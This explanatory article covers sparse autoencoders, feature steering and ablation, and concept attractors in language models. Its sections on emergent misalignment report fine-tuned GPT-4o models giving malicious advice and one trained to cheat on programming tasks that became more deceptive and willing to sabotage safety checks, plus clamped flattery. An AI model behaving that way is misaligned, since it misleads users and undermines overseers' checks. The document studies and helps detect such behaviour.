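# Whether a language model's internal features explain which concepts attract or distract its outputs

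## What features are, and what it means for a concept to attract or distract

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models bring up certain subjects unasked, or stay on them after the conversation has moved on. Material that is merely familiar or present in the prompt can also make them give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise get right. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, is one way to look for an explanation. Researchers split the network's internal activity into "features", each standing for a concept, and test which features push the output one way or another. Since 2023 they have usually done the splitting with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They disagree about how much the features explain.

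### From tokens to the residual stream

The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the list at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe as the channel connecting all the parts. After layer ℓ the total is

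h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to ℓ)

where h₀ is the list from the table. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that researchers usually drop for simplicity.) After the last layer the model turns the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a next token on the strength of those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

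An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out what each component contributed to it, and they can add to it or subtract from it to see how the scores change.

### Concepts as directions, and why the directions overlap

A single neuron, one entry in the wide intermediate list inside a feed-forward network, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

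The alternative is to look for a concept in a direction, a fixed pattern across many entries which an activation can contain to a greater or lesser degree. Under the linear representation hypothesis, one can measure a concept's strength by how far the activation extends along its direction, and adding more of the direction should bring more of the concept into the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, so a curved surface could qualify. They also caution that finding one direction that turns a behaviour on and off does not show that the model represents the behaviour only in that direction.

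In a space of 512 dimensions, only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be *nearly* at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this to store more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in tiny networks that had to squeeze a set of artificial features through a narrow layer and then rebuild them. When a network had five features and two dimensions, and the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones as overlapping directions. Purely linear networks never did this, because it requires a step that sets negative values to zero and so filters out small amounts of noise.

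When one feature is active, any feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this noise interference. Overlapping directions still benefit the model as long as few features are active at once. Interference could conceivably also let a concept affect an unrelated output, though experiments on toy networks can't show that this happens in a real model.

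No one has established that superposition occurs in large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though no directions overlap.

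### Sparse autoencoders

If directions outnumber dimensions and overlap, nobody can read them off the activations by inspection. Researchers therefore record a great many activations from a finished model and train a separate network, the SAE, to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Here x is the activation, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, b is a constant offset, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or greater, giving the strength of entry i on this activation. Each entry is a latent: a feature as that particular SAE has learned it. To compute the strengths, the SAE multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to minimise

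L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

averaged over the recorded activations, where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The squared error punishes lost information. The other term charges for every unit of strength, which drives most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets the price. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, spell out the trade-off: without the charge an SAE could rebuild its input and separate nothing, while a high λ gives very sparse descriptions that lose information. The fixed length of the directions closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise halve every strength, double every direction, and pay less for the same result.

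The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the SAE underestimates how strong a latent is. If a latent's true strength is 1 and the SAE's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimate is 0.9. Several later designs avoid this. A Top-k SAE, for instance, keeps the k strongest latents and sets the others to zero, without a penalty.

Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on sparse dictionaries since the 1990s. In the autumn of 2023, two papers argued for using SAEs on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it from sample texts and then predict, from the description alone,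 where it would be active on other texts. The latents scored higher than neurons and older decomposition methods, though the margin was almost zero in the final layer and the absolute scores were modest. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. One latent tracked Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-4.

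### Removing and clamping a latent

A toy case with two-number activations shows the basic operations. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, and suppose that latent 1 has strength 2 and latent 2 has strength 1. Then

x = 2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2.6, 0.8)

Ablation removes a latent. Subtracting 1d₂ leaves (2, 0), and the rest of the model runs on the altered activation. Some researchers set the latent to its average value instead of zero because they think zero may itself be an unusual state. If latent 2 averages 0.3, the activation becomes (2.18, 0.24).

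Clamping holds a latent at a chosen value whatever the input. If latent 2 is clamped at 5, the activation becomes 2d₁ + 5d₂ = (5, 4), which is the same as adding 4d₂ to the original activation. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction to change what a model writes, and clamping is one way to do it. Suppose that a later part of the model depends only on the second coordinate, and that a high value makes the word "bridge" more likely. Ablating latent 2 lowers that coordinate from 0.8 to 0, while clamping the latent at 5 raises it to 4.

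Latent 2 has a strength of 1, but projecting x onto d₂ gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. The extra 1.2 comes from latent 1, which has a strength of 2 and whose direction overlaps with d₂ by 0.6. A detector that used only this projection would give the concept more than twice the strength that the SAE does. Bricken and colleagues found that trained SAEs partly correct for this: when two latents have similar directions, the weights that detect them point further apart than the directions do, which reduces the crosstalk.

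Adding a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), creates a deeper problem, because the same x can now be written exactly as either 2d₁ + 1d₂ or 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. An SAE's loss favours the first because it penalises the sum of the strengths, which is 3 for the first and 3.4 for the second. The model's output gives no reason to favour either, since subtracting 0.8d₃ takes the second coordinate to 0 just as subtracting 1d₂ does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that finding a sparse set of directions that rebuild the data well doesn't by itself show that the set is unique.

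### Attraction and distraction

A concept attracts a model's outputs when it appears in them more often, or persists longer, than the input warrants. Judging what the input warrants requires a baseline. To measure frequency, one can fix a set of prompts, count the share of outputs that contain the concept, and subtract the share in a reference set, such as human answers to the same prompts. Suppose someone asks a model for twenty short stories without setting a theme, and nine of them include a lighthouse. If one in twenty stories by human writers given the same request includes a lighthouse, the attraction is 40 percentage points. To measure persistence, one can count the replies between the user's last mention of a subject and the model's last mention of it.

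The choice of reference matters a good deal. Measured against another model with the same weakness for lighthouses, the attraction would be zero.

A model is distracted when irrelevant material, either familiar or present in the prompt, makes its answer worse. Researchers can measure this by writing pairs of prompts that have the same correct answer and differ only in the irrelevant material, then calculating the drop in accuracy. For example, suppose a train leaves at 14:10 and the journey lasts 50 minutes, so it arrives at 15:00. If the second prompt adds a sentence about a 20-minute queue at the station café, a distracted model answers 15:20. When the suspected cause is familiarity, as with a famous riddle altered so that the famous answer is wrong, researchers can compare accuracy on the altered riddle with accuracy on a new problem of equal difficulty.

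Continuing with a concept does not by itself count as attraction or distraction. Bricken and colleagues found latents that reactivate themselves through the text the model produces. A latent for base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", and those tokens activate the latent again at the next step. This loop could plausibly explain why a concept persists. But base64 strings normally continue for many tokens, so the loop would count as attraction only if it kept going past the point where the string should have ended.

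### Two senses of "attractor"

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from many different starting points. Writers on language models use the word for two quite different systems, so it helps to have a separate name for each use.

A concept attractor is a region of activation space where the activations from prompts about one concept are said to converge, over successive layers or repeated passes through them. The test is whether the distances between these activations shrink, which mathematicians call contraction. A conversational attractor is a theme or manner that long conversations settle into, turn by turn, from many different openings. The evidence for this kind comes from transcripts.

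Evidence that a model's activations converge does not show that its conversations settle on a theme, or vice versa. Activations for a hundred prompts about cooking might converge in the middle layers simply because they encode the topic, even if conversations about cooking move on to unrelated subjects. Conversations might also settle on a theme because each reply adds more of it to the text the model continues from, without any special region inside the network. To connect the two, a researcher would have to show that the internal region affects which tokens the model generates and that those tokens bring its activations back to the region.

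### Four standards for an explanation

Suppose someone says that a certain feature explains why a model keeps mentioning lighthouses. The claim can meet any of four standards:

1. Activity: the feature is active when the behaviour occurs.
2. Addition: adding the feature produces the behaviour.
3. Removal: removing the feature from cases where the behaviour arose naturally stops it.
4. Prediction: the feature predicts the behaviour in new cases, which played no part in finding it.

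A feature's activity is the easiest property to establish and also the easiest to overrate. Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature, so strong activity does not guarantee an effect on the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether models' explanations of their own answers draw on the cue that produced the answer. According to the paper, information about a cue can be easy to read from the early layers merely because the cue's words are in the prompt. Similarly, an SAE latent for lighthouses will be active in a text full of lighthouses, regardless of why they appear.

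Addition produces striking demonstrations, such as Golden Gate Claude, the 2024 version of Claude in which Anthropic clamped a latent for the bridge. But it can reveal little about natural behaviour, because adding a direction can change a behaviour that something else normally causes. In the toy case, the activation (2, 1) is made of 2d₁ + 1d₃, so the reading on the second coordinate is 1 while latent 2 is inactive. Clamping latent 2 at 5 would raise that reading to 5, even though latent 2 contributed nothing to the original reading.

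Removing a latent directly tests whether it contributes to a behaviour, provided that the researcher starts from cases where the behaviour occurred without any intervention. The test can still mislead in both directions. If two latents carry the same information, removing one may change nothing even though it was contributing. If removal damages the model's output generally, the behaviour will stop too, so a fair test also removes other latents of similar strength and compares the results. Each removal requires another run of the model, so many studies screen latents with attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect with less computation.

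An edit's average effect can also differ from its effect on a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If editing an activation changes how often a model refuses across a set of prompts, the researcher has learned about that edit's effect on the set. The researcher still doesn't know whether the edit would have changed the reply to one particular prompt, which is a separate, counterfactual question.

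Testing explanations by what they predict guards against those that fit only the examples they came from. Joshi and colleagues cite ablations that suppress a behaviour on test prompts but are unreliable on other kinds of prompts, and automated feature descriptions that score well even on random structure.

The Arabic-script latent does well by these standards. It was active on Arabic text, and subtracting it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues held it at its maximum while the model continued the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the continuations changed as its label would suggest. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a similar latent (a correlation of 0.91). This suggests that the latent didn't arise by chance in one training run, but it doesn't show that the latent can predict new behaviour. All of these results came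 from a one-layer model, and the behaviour needed no explanation, since Arabic text usually continues in Arabic.

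## The view that single features drive what a model says

The simplest explanation for why a model returns to a concept is that it has a feature for that concept, and the feature causes the model to mention it. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have made the strongest case for this view. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) changed single latents in one of Anthropic's commercial models and called the results "compelling evidence that our interpretations of features line up with how they are used". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that one direction in GPT-4o "most sensitively controls" whether the model turns malicious after a certain kind of training. Others have since claimed causal roles for latents active on names a model recognises, and for one labelled "provocative".

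Researchers label a latent based on the texts that activate it. On this view, that label also describes how the model's output changes when they turn the latent up or down.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Before 2024 nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

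The researchers labelled latents by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. For four latents with simple labels, they then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well roughly 1,000 passages that activated each latent fitted its label. Passages that strongly activated a latent fitted its label well, and those that weakly activated it fitted less well. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text, and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

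The researchers picked those four latents because they were easy to interpret. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents easier to interpret on average. All of this evidence concerns whether the bridge is present when the latent is active. The researchers said they had found it hard to measure rigorously whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present.

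They then clamped individual latents to chosen values. At every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, added the error back and ran the rest of the model. When they clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest value on the SAE's training texts, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later used the same latent for Golden Gate Claude, which it released to the public.

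Other latents had similarly recognisable effects. With a latent for flattery set to five times its maximum, Claude lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". Clamping a latent for errors in computer code to a high value made Claude produce an error message for code that had no error. Clamping the same latent far below zero on faulty code made Claude predict what the code would have printed without the bug.

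The researchers chose these labels from texts where the latents were active, then clamped the latents in texts where they were inactive. The labels therefore predicted something new, which partly meets the fourth standard. But they predicted the effect of an intervention rather than what the model writes without one.

Templeton and colleagues also reported that they usually had to set a latent to a value outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one latent at a time, while in ordinary text several related latents are active together. Values that were too extreme, such as 100 times the observed maximum, produced nonsense, like one token repeated forever.

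Suppose five related latents each add 1 point to the score for the word "bridge" when fully active. A text about the bridge activates all five and adds 5 points. Clamping one latent at its maximum adds only 1 point, which may not be enough to change the output. Clamping it at ten times its maximum adds 10 points, twice what the whole group normally adds. The experiment shows that the latent can dominate the output, but in this example it normally contributes only a fifth of the effect. If the researchers' suspicion is right, the need for such high values is a reason to think that mentions of the bridge normally depend on a group of latents.

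### Removing latents at their natural strength

Defenders of the view can reply with better evidence than Golden Gate Claude, because the same paper also reports experiments in which Templeton and colleagues removed latents that had become active without intervention.

In one prompt, John said he wanted to be alone, and the model had to complete "John feels". The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the score for "sad" relative to "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one represented sadness and the other a need to be alone. So by the middle of the network, the model had already partly inferred John's mood and was still using his statement that he wanted to be alone.

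In a second prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and compared the right answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five latents whose removal mattered most represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would go through. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This suggests that removal identified the latents each answer depended on, not everything connected with Bryant.

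Activity, the first standard, would have been a poor way to identify these latents. The Lakers latent was the 70th most active on the Bryant prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Across the John and Bryant prompts, a latent's activity had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of removing it, compared with about 0.81 for its attribution.

These results meet the third standard for two prompts. The authors called the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When Albany was replaced with a different word, the method sometimes found latents for trivia or geography in general, and on some other prompts it found only latents for the input or output words. Even the Bryant answer depended on at least five latents, so the test better supports the claim that individual latents contribute to an answer than the claim that one of them drives it.

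What counts as a single latent also depends on the size of the dictionary. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Crediting an output to "the San Francisco feature" could therefore mean crediting one latent or eleven.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that its dictionaries missed many of the model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer would take more computing power than training the model had. They also had no independent way to check whether an SAE had found the right features, since the loss it minimises is only a proxy for finding them.

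They compared latents with a simpler method, which takes the difference between activations on one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. In five of seven cases, the latent steered the model usefully and the simple difference did not. But they had chosen all seven because steering with the latent worked, so the comparison favoured latents.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's case begins with a behaviour that appears without clamping. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

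Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They trained one model only on bad advice about cars. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, according to OpenAI. The original GPT-4o's list began with freelance work, so compared with the original model, this is a clear case of attraction.

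Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers at strengths where at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

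The most powerful of the ten was latent #10, numbered for having the tenth-largest rise in activity. It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German fighter pilot joking about shooting up buildings. In chat transcripts, it was most active on offensive exchanges and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The researchers named it the toxic persona latent. Most of the other nine related to sarcasm or fiction.

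Adding latent #10's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and higher strengths increased the effect. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. OpenAI reported that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. At strengths high enough to cause misalignment, answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off, and OpenAI compared the method to a "blunt instrument".

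Subtracting a direction nearly meets the removal standard, but it can go too far. An SAE never gives a latent a strength below zero. If latent #10 has a strength of 1 on some token and a researcher subtracts 4, the result is equivalent to −3, whereas removal would stop at 0. The drop in misalignment is consistent with the fine-tuned models depending on this latent, but it could also come from pushing them into a state opposed to malice, regardless of what caused the malice. Setting the latent to zero would help distinguish between these explanations.

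Latent #10 also did not account for everything the fine-tuned models did. Steering with it produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

The prediction results are stronger evidence. In the main comparison, the rise in latent #10's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That was partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. But they also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, latent #10's activity rose substantially, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers began to appear at 25% bad examples for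 health advice and 75% for code.

Similarly, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the misalignment test, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a comparable model that didn't cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety checks. In both cases, the latent gave information that the standard test of the model's answers did not.

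A latent can predict a behaviour without causing it. Latent #10 is a good candidate for a cause because it predicts the behaviour and can also be used to steer it in both directions. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads.

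Fine-tuning on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, also led to answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but latent #10 was not very active in these models. Their answers were often close to incoherent, and the researchers think a different process was probably at work. They also point out that their task was easier because they knew what behaviour to look for, the behaviour was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

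### When helpful latents weaken

Ranking latents by how much their activity rises misses any that matter because their activity falls. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had dropped most after training on bad advice and tested whether increasing their activity would correct the models' misalignment.

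Steering with several of the latents reduced misalignment. The most effective was the one whose activation had dropped most, which OpenAI numbered #−1. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while every other latent that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent. On web pages, latent #−1 was most active on instructional and explanatory writing. In chats, it peaked at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it was the most active latent. OpenAI concluded that it represents the model's usual persona as a helpful assistant. Most of the other effective latents were related to answering questions or giving advice, though one was related to sad news, which fits this explanation less well.

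The toxic persona latent could push models towards misalignment or away from it. For many of the helpful latents, adding them repaired a misaligned model, but subtracting them from an aligned one had relatively little effect. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic latents as driving misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it.

A concept's own feature may not fully explain why the concept turns up in a model's output. A model might keep mentioning lighthouses partly because something that usually keeps it on topic has weakened, and a search limited to lighthouse features would miss that cause.

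By the four standards, the repair is an addition test, although it starts from a natural loss of activity. OpenAI added each direction on every token at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, rather than matching the strength to what each model had lost. So the experiment shows that the helpful latents are enough to restore good behaviour, but not how much of the bad behaviour came from losing them.

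### Groups of latents that are active together

If ordinary outputs depend on several related latents, changing the whole set should work better than changing one. Deng, Hu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model with an SAE for every layer, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2026).

The researchers began with simple prompts, such as one asking for the capital of China. In each layer, they collected the five most active latents at every token. They linked latents in neighbouring layers when their activity rose and fell together across the prompt (a correlation above 0.9), and discarded latents that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. They then chose by hand which of the resulting small groups stood for a country, such as China, and which for a relation, such as "capital of".

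Removing these groups had specific effects. Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the group for capitals, it had no clear answer, and its top choices included "the" and "China". These results come from removal at natural strength and are easy to interpret, but the researchers had picked some of the groups because removing them changed the answers in a sensible way.

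Next they swapped groups, removing one and amplifying another. When they removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model gave "English" a 71% probability as the answer to a question about China's language. They worded the questions differently from the prompts they had taken the groups from, so the groups had to work in a new setting. They counted a swap as a success if the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified group.

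| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts, whole groups | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Country facts, one latent per concept or relation | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words, whole groups | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, whole groups | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results support both sides in part. A single well-chosen latent was enough about four times in five, which is impressive for such a simple intervention. But when the researchers swapped countries, using the whole group of latents cut failures from 17% to 4%, so the single latent captured only part of what the model used.

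The verb task went much worse, and swapping in the relations "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a country can correspond to a fairly fixed set of words to promote, while a synonym depends on the word in question, so the verb task may rely more on attention.

The researchers also checked for general damage. Removing the groups for one country question left accuracy on the others at 100% and lowered accuracy on translation only to 93%. Removing the verb groups was less precise and lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

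The latents' published descriptions were an unreliable guide to which groups mattered. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland. The method also leaves out latents that are active on a great deal of text, even though removing them in preliminary tests made the output incoherent.

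### What the other latents may do

The view that single features drive what a model says is simplest when a latent directly raises the scores of certain words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to estimate how many latents work this way, without running any text through the model. They applied the model's final scoring step to the direction that each latent adds to the residual stream. One latent in Gemma 2 9B raises the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

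A latent passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last.

The figure of "about a quarter" depends partly on where Liu and Deng set their three cut-offs. They put each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so no more than half the latents in that layer could pass all three. If the three measures had been unrelated, only one in eight would have passed. The differences between layers were less sensitive than the overall figure, and their pattern stayed roughly the same when the cut-offs moved.

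Removing the latents supported the classification. Liu and Deng took 100 passing latents from each of several layers in two models and set each latent to zero on the prompt where it was most active. They compared each passing latent with a non-passing one that was active at the same position and wrote a direction of similar size. The passing latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs. Removing a passing latent typically changed the token's score by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.13 or less for the comparison latents. If nothing else changes, a difference of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a difference of 7.1 by about 1,200.

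This is some of the best evidence for the single-feature view, because the researchers predicted from the weights which token would be affected and never raised a latent above its natural range. However, they tested each latent on the prompt that activated it most, so its effect on a typical prompt is probably smaller. A change in one token's score also doesn't show that a latent can produce a theme that persists through a whole reply.

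Latents that fail the test may still have a specific function. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many latents detect particular input tokens and pass that information on without favouring any particular output. Others affect attention. In an attention layer, each position in the text produces a query and a key, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how strongly the first draws on the second. A latent can alter either. When Liu and Deng removed latents that their analysis had flagged as important for queries, the typical effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a matched latent. For latents flagged as important for keys, it was 9 to 37 times. A latent can have more than one of these roles, and the analysis doesn't cover effects on the feed-forward networks in later layers.

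A latent that works through attention could make a model return to a concept without directly raising the score of any word for it. For example, if someone mentions a lighthouse early in a conversation, the latent could make later positions draw more heavily on that mention, and the model would copy the word from there. Removing the latent might stop the repetition, but a list of the tokens it favours would not explain why.

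## The view that a concept pulls through a region of activation space

In the experiments described so far, researchers moved an activation along one or a few directions and watched the output. Another possibility is that the output depends on the activation's overall position. On this view, each familiar concept has its own region of activation space, and the layers move the activations for prompts about that concept into it. Chytas and Singh (2026) give the fullest version of this view in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They call the regions attractors and propose a mathematical mechanism for them. They also suggest that as the model writes, its layers keep drawing the activations for new tokens back to the same region, which would explain why a model stays on a subject.

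The idea might also explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a single latent far above its normal range to get an interesting effect, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If the layers pull activations back towards a region, a small change will fade, and only a large one will move the activation out of that region.

### Contraction, fixed points and basins

A contraction is a function that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Formally, φ is a contraction if there is a number s below 1 such that

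‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ s‖x − y‖ for every x and y

The function φ(x) = 0.5x + 5 has s = 0.5. The starting points 0 and 20 go to 5 and 15, then to 7.5 and 12.5, then to 8.75 and 11.25. The gap halves each time, and both points approach 10, which is a fixed point because φ(10) = 10. A contraction has only one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly leads to it from any starting point. If something pushes the state from 10 to 14, the effect fades as the state moves to 12, then 11, then 10.5.

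A single contraction can't keep two concepts apart, because applying it repeatedly brings every starting point to the same place. Other functions can, such as one that halves the distance to 10 for positive numbers and the distance to −10 for negative ones. This function takes 3 to 6.5 and on towards 10, and takes −3 to −6.5 and on towards −10. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the positive numbers are the basin of 10. A point pushed from 10 to 2 returns towards 10, but a point pushed from 10 to −2 moves towards −10.

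An iterated function system is a finite set of contractions. Each step applies all of them to a set of points and combines the results. With f₁(x) = x/3 and f₂(x) = x/3 + 2/3, the interval from 0 to 1 becomes two shorter intervals, 0 to 1/3 and 2/3 to 1, then four, then eight. The limit is the system's attractor, a fractal with the same pattern at every scale.

Chytas and Singh adopted this framework partly because they saw clusters within clusters. At layer 16 of 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, prompts containing arithmetic examples clustered first by number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, then by the number added or subtracted. The researchers say the pattern resembles a fractal but that they can't fully characterise it. Three levels of grouping are weak evidence for a fractal, since ordinary hierarchies such as library catalogues have them too.

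### Evidence that prompts about one concept gather

Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and Harry Potter. The prompts shared almost no keywords. One asked who Gandalf the Grey was, and another asked about the significance of Mount Doom. At layer 24, the activations formed four distinct groups. Activations for programming languages formed groups at layer 19, those for literary works at layer 18 and those for natural languages at layer 27. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters showed similar groups at other depths.

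The researchers scored each layer by taking the average distance between the groups' means and subtracting the average distance of each activation from its own group's mean, then chose the layer with the highest score. How distinct the groups are at that layer is more informative than the existence of a best layer, which is not evidence for an attractor because some layer must always score highest.

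Chytas and Singh also used the mean activation of each group as an estimate of its attractor. When they applied the model's final scoring step to these means, the top words for *Star Wars* included "Jedi" and "Skywalker". Those for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Tolkien", "Auckland" and "NZ", and those for Harry Potter included the pound sign. Some of these words appeared in none of the prompts, so the means reflect associations as well as wording. But the list for Narnia also included "Tolkien", and they didn't check whether a single prompt's activation would produce much the same words.

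They also tried to recover the contraction. For each concept, they looked for a contractive matrix M, a vector t and a number of repetitions such that applying φ(h) = Mh + t repeatedly to the activations at layer 0 would give those at the chosen layer. They illustrate the fit with a plot of four concepts but don't report its error or any test on held-out prompts.

Even a close fit would be weak evidence of a pull, because a contractive map can fit any tight cluster, however the model produced it. For example, if M is zero and t is the group's mean at layer 24, the map is a contraction that sends every starting point to the mean in one step, and its error is the spread of the group. To show more than clustering, the fitted map would need to have a lower error than this trivial one on new prompts, or its intermediate steps would need to match the model's intermediate layers.

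The collage theorem, which Chytas and Singh cite, states that if a contraction barely moves a set, the set lies close to the contraction's attractor. For example, φ(x) = 0.5x + 5 moves 9 to 9.5, a distance of 0.5, so 9 must lie within 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 of the fixed point. The theorem could place a group of activations near the attractor of the fitted map, but it wouldn't show that the model's own layers have an attractor there.

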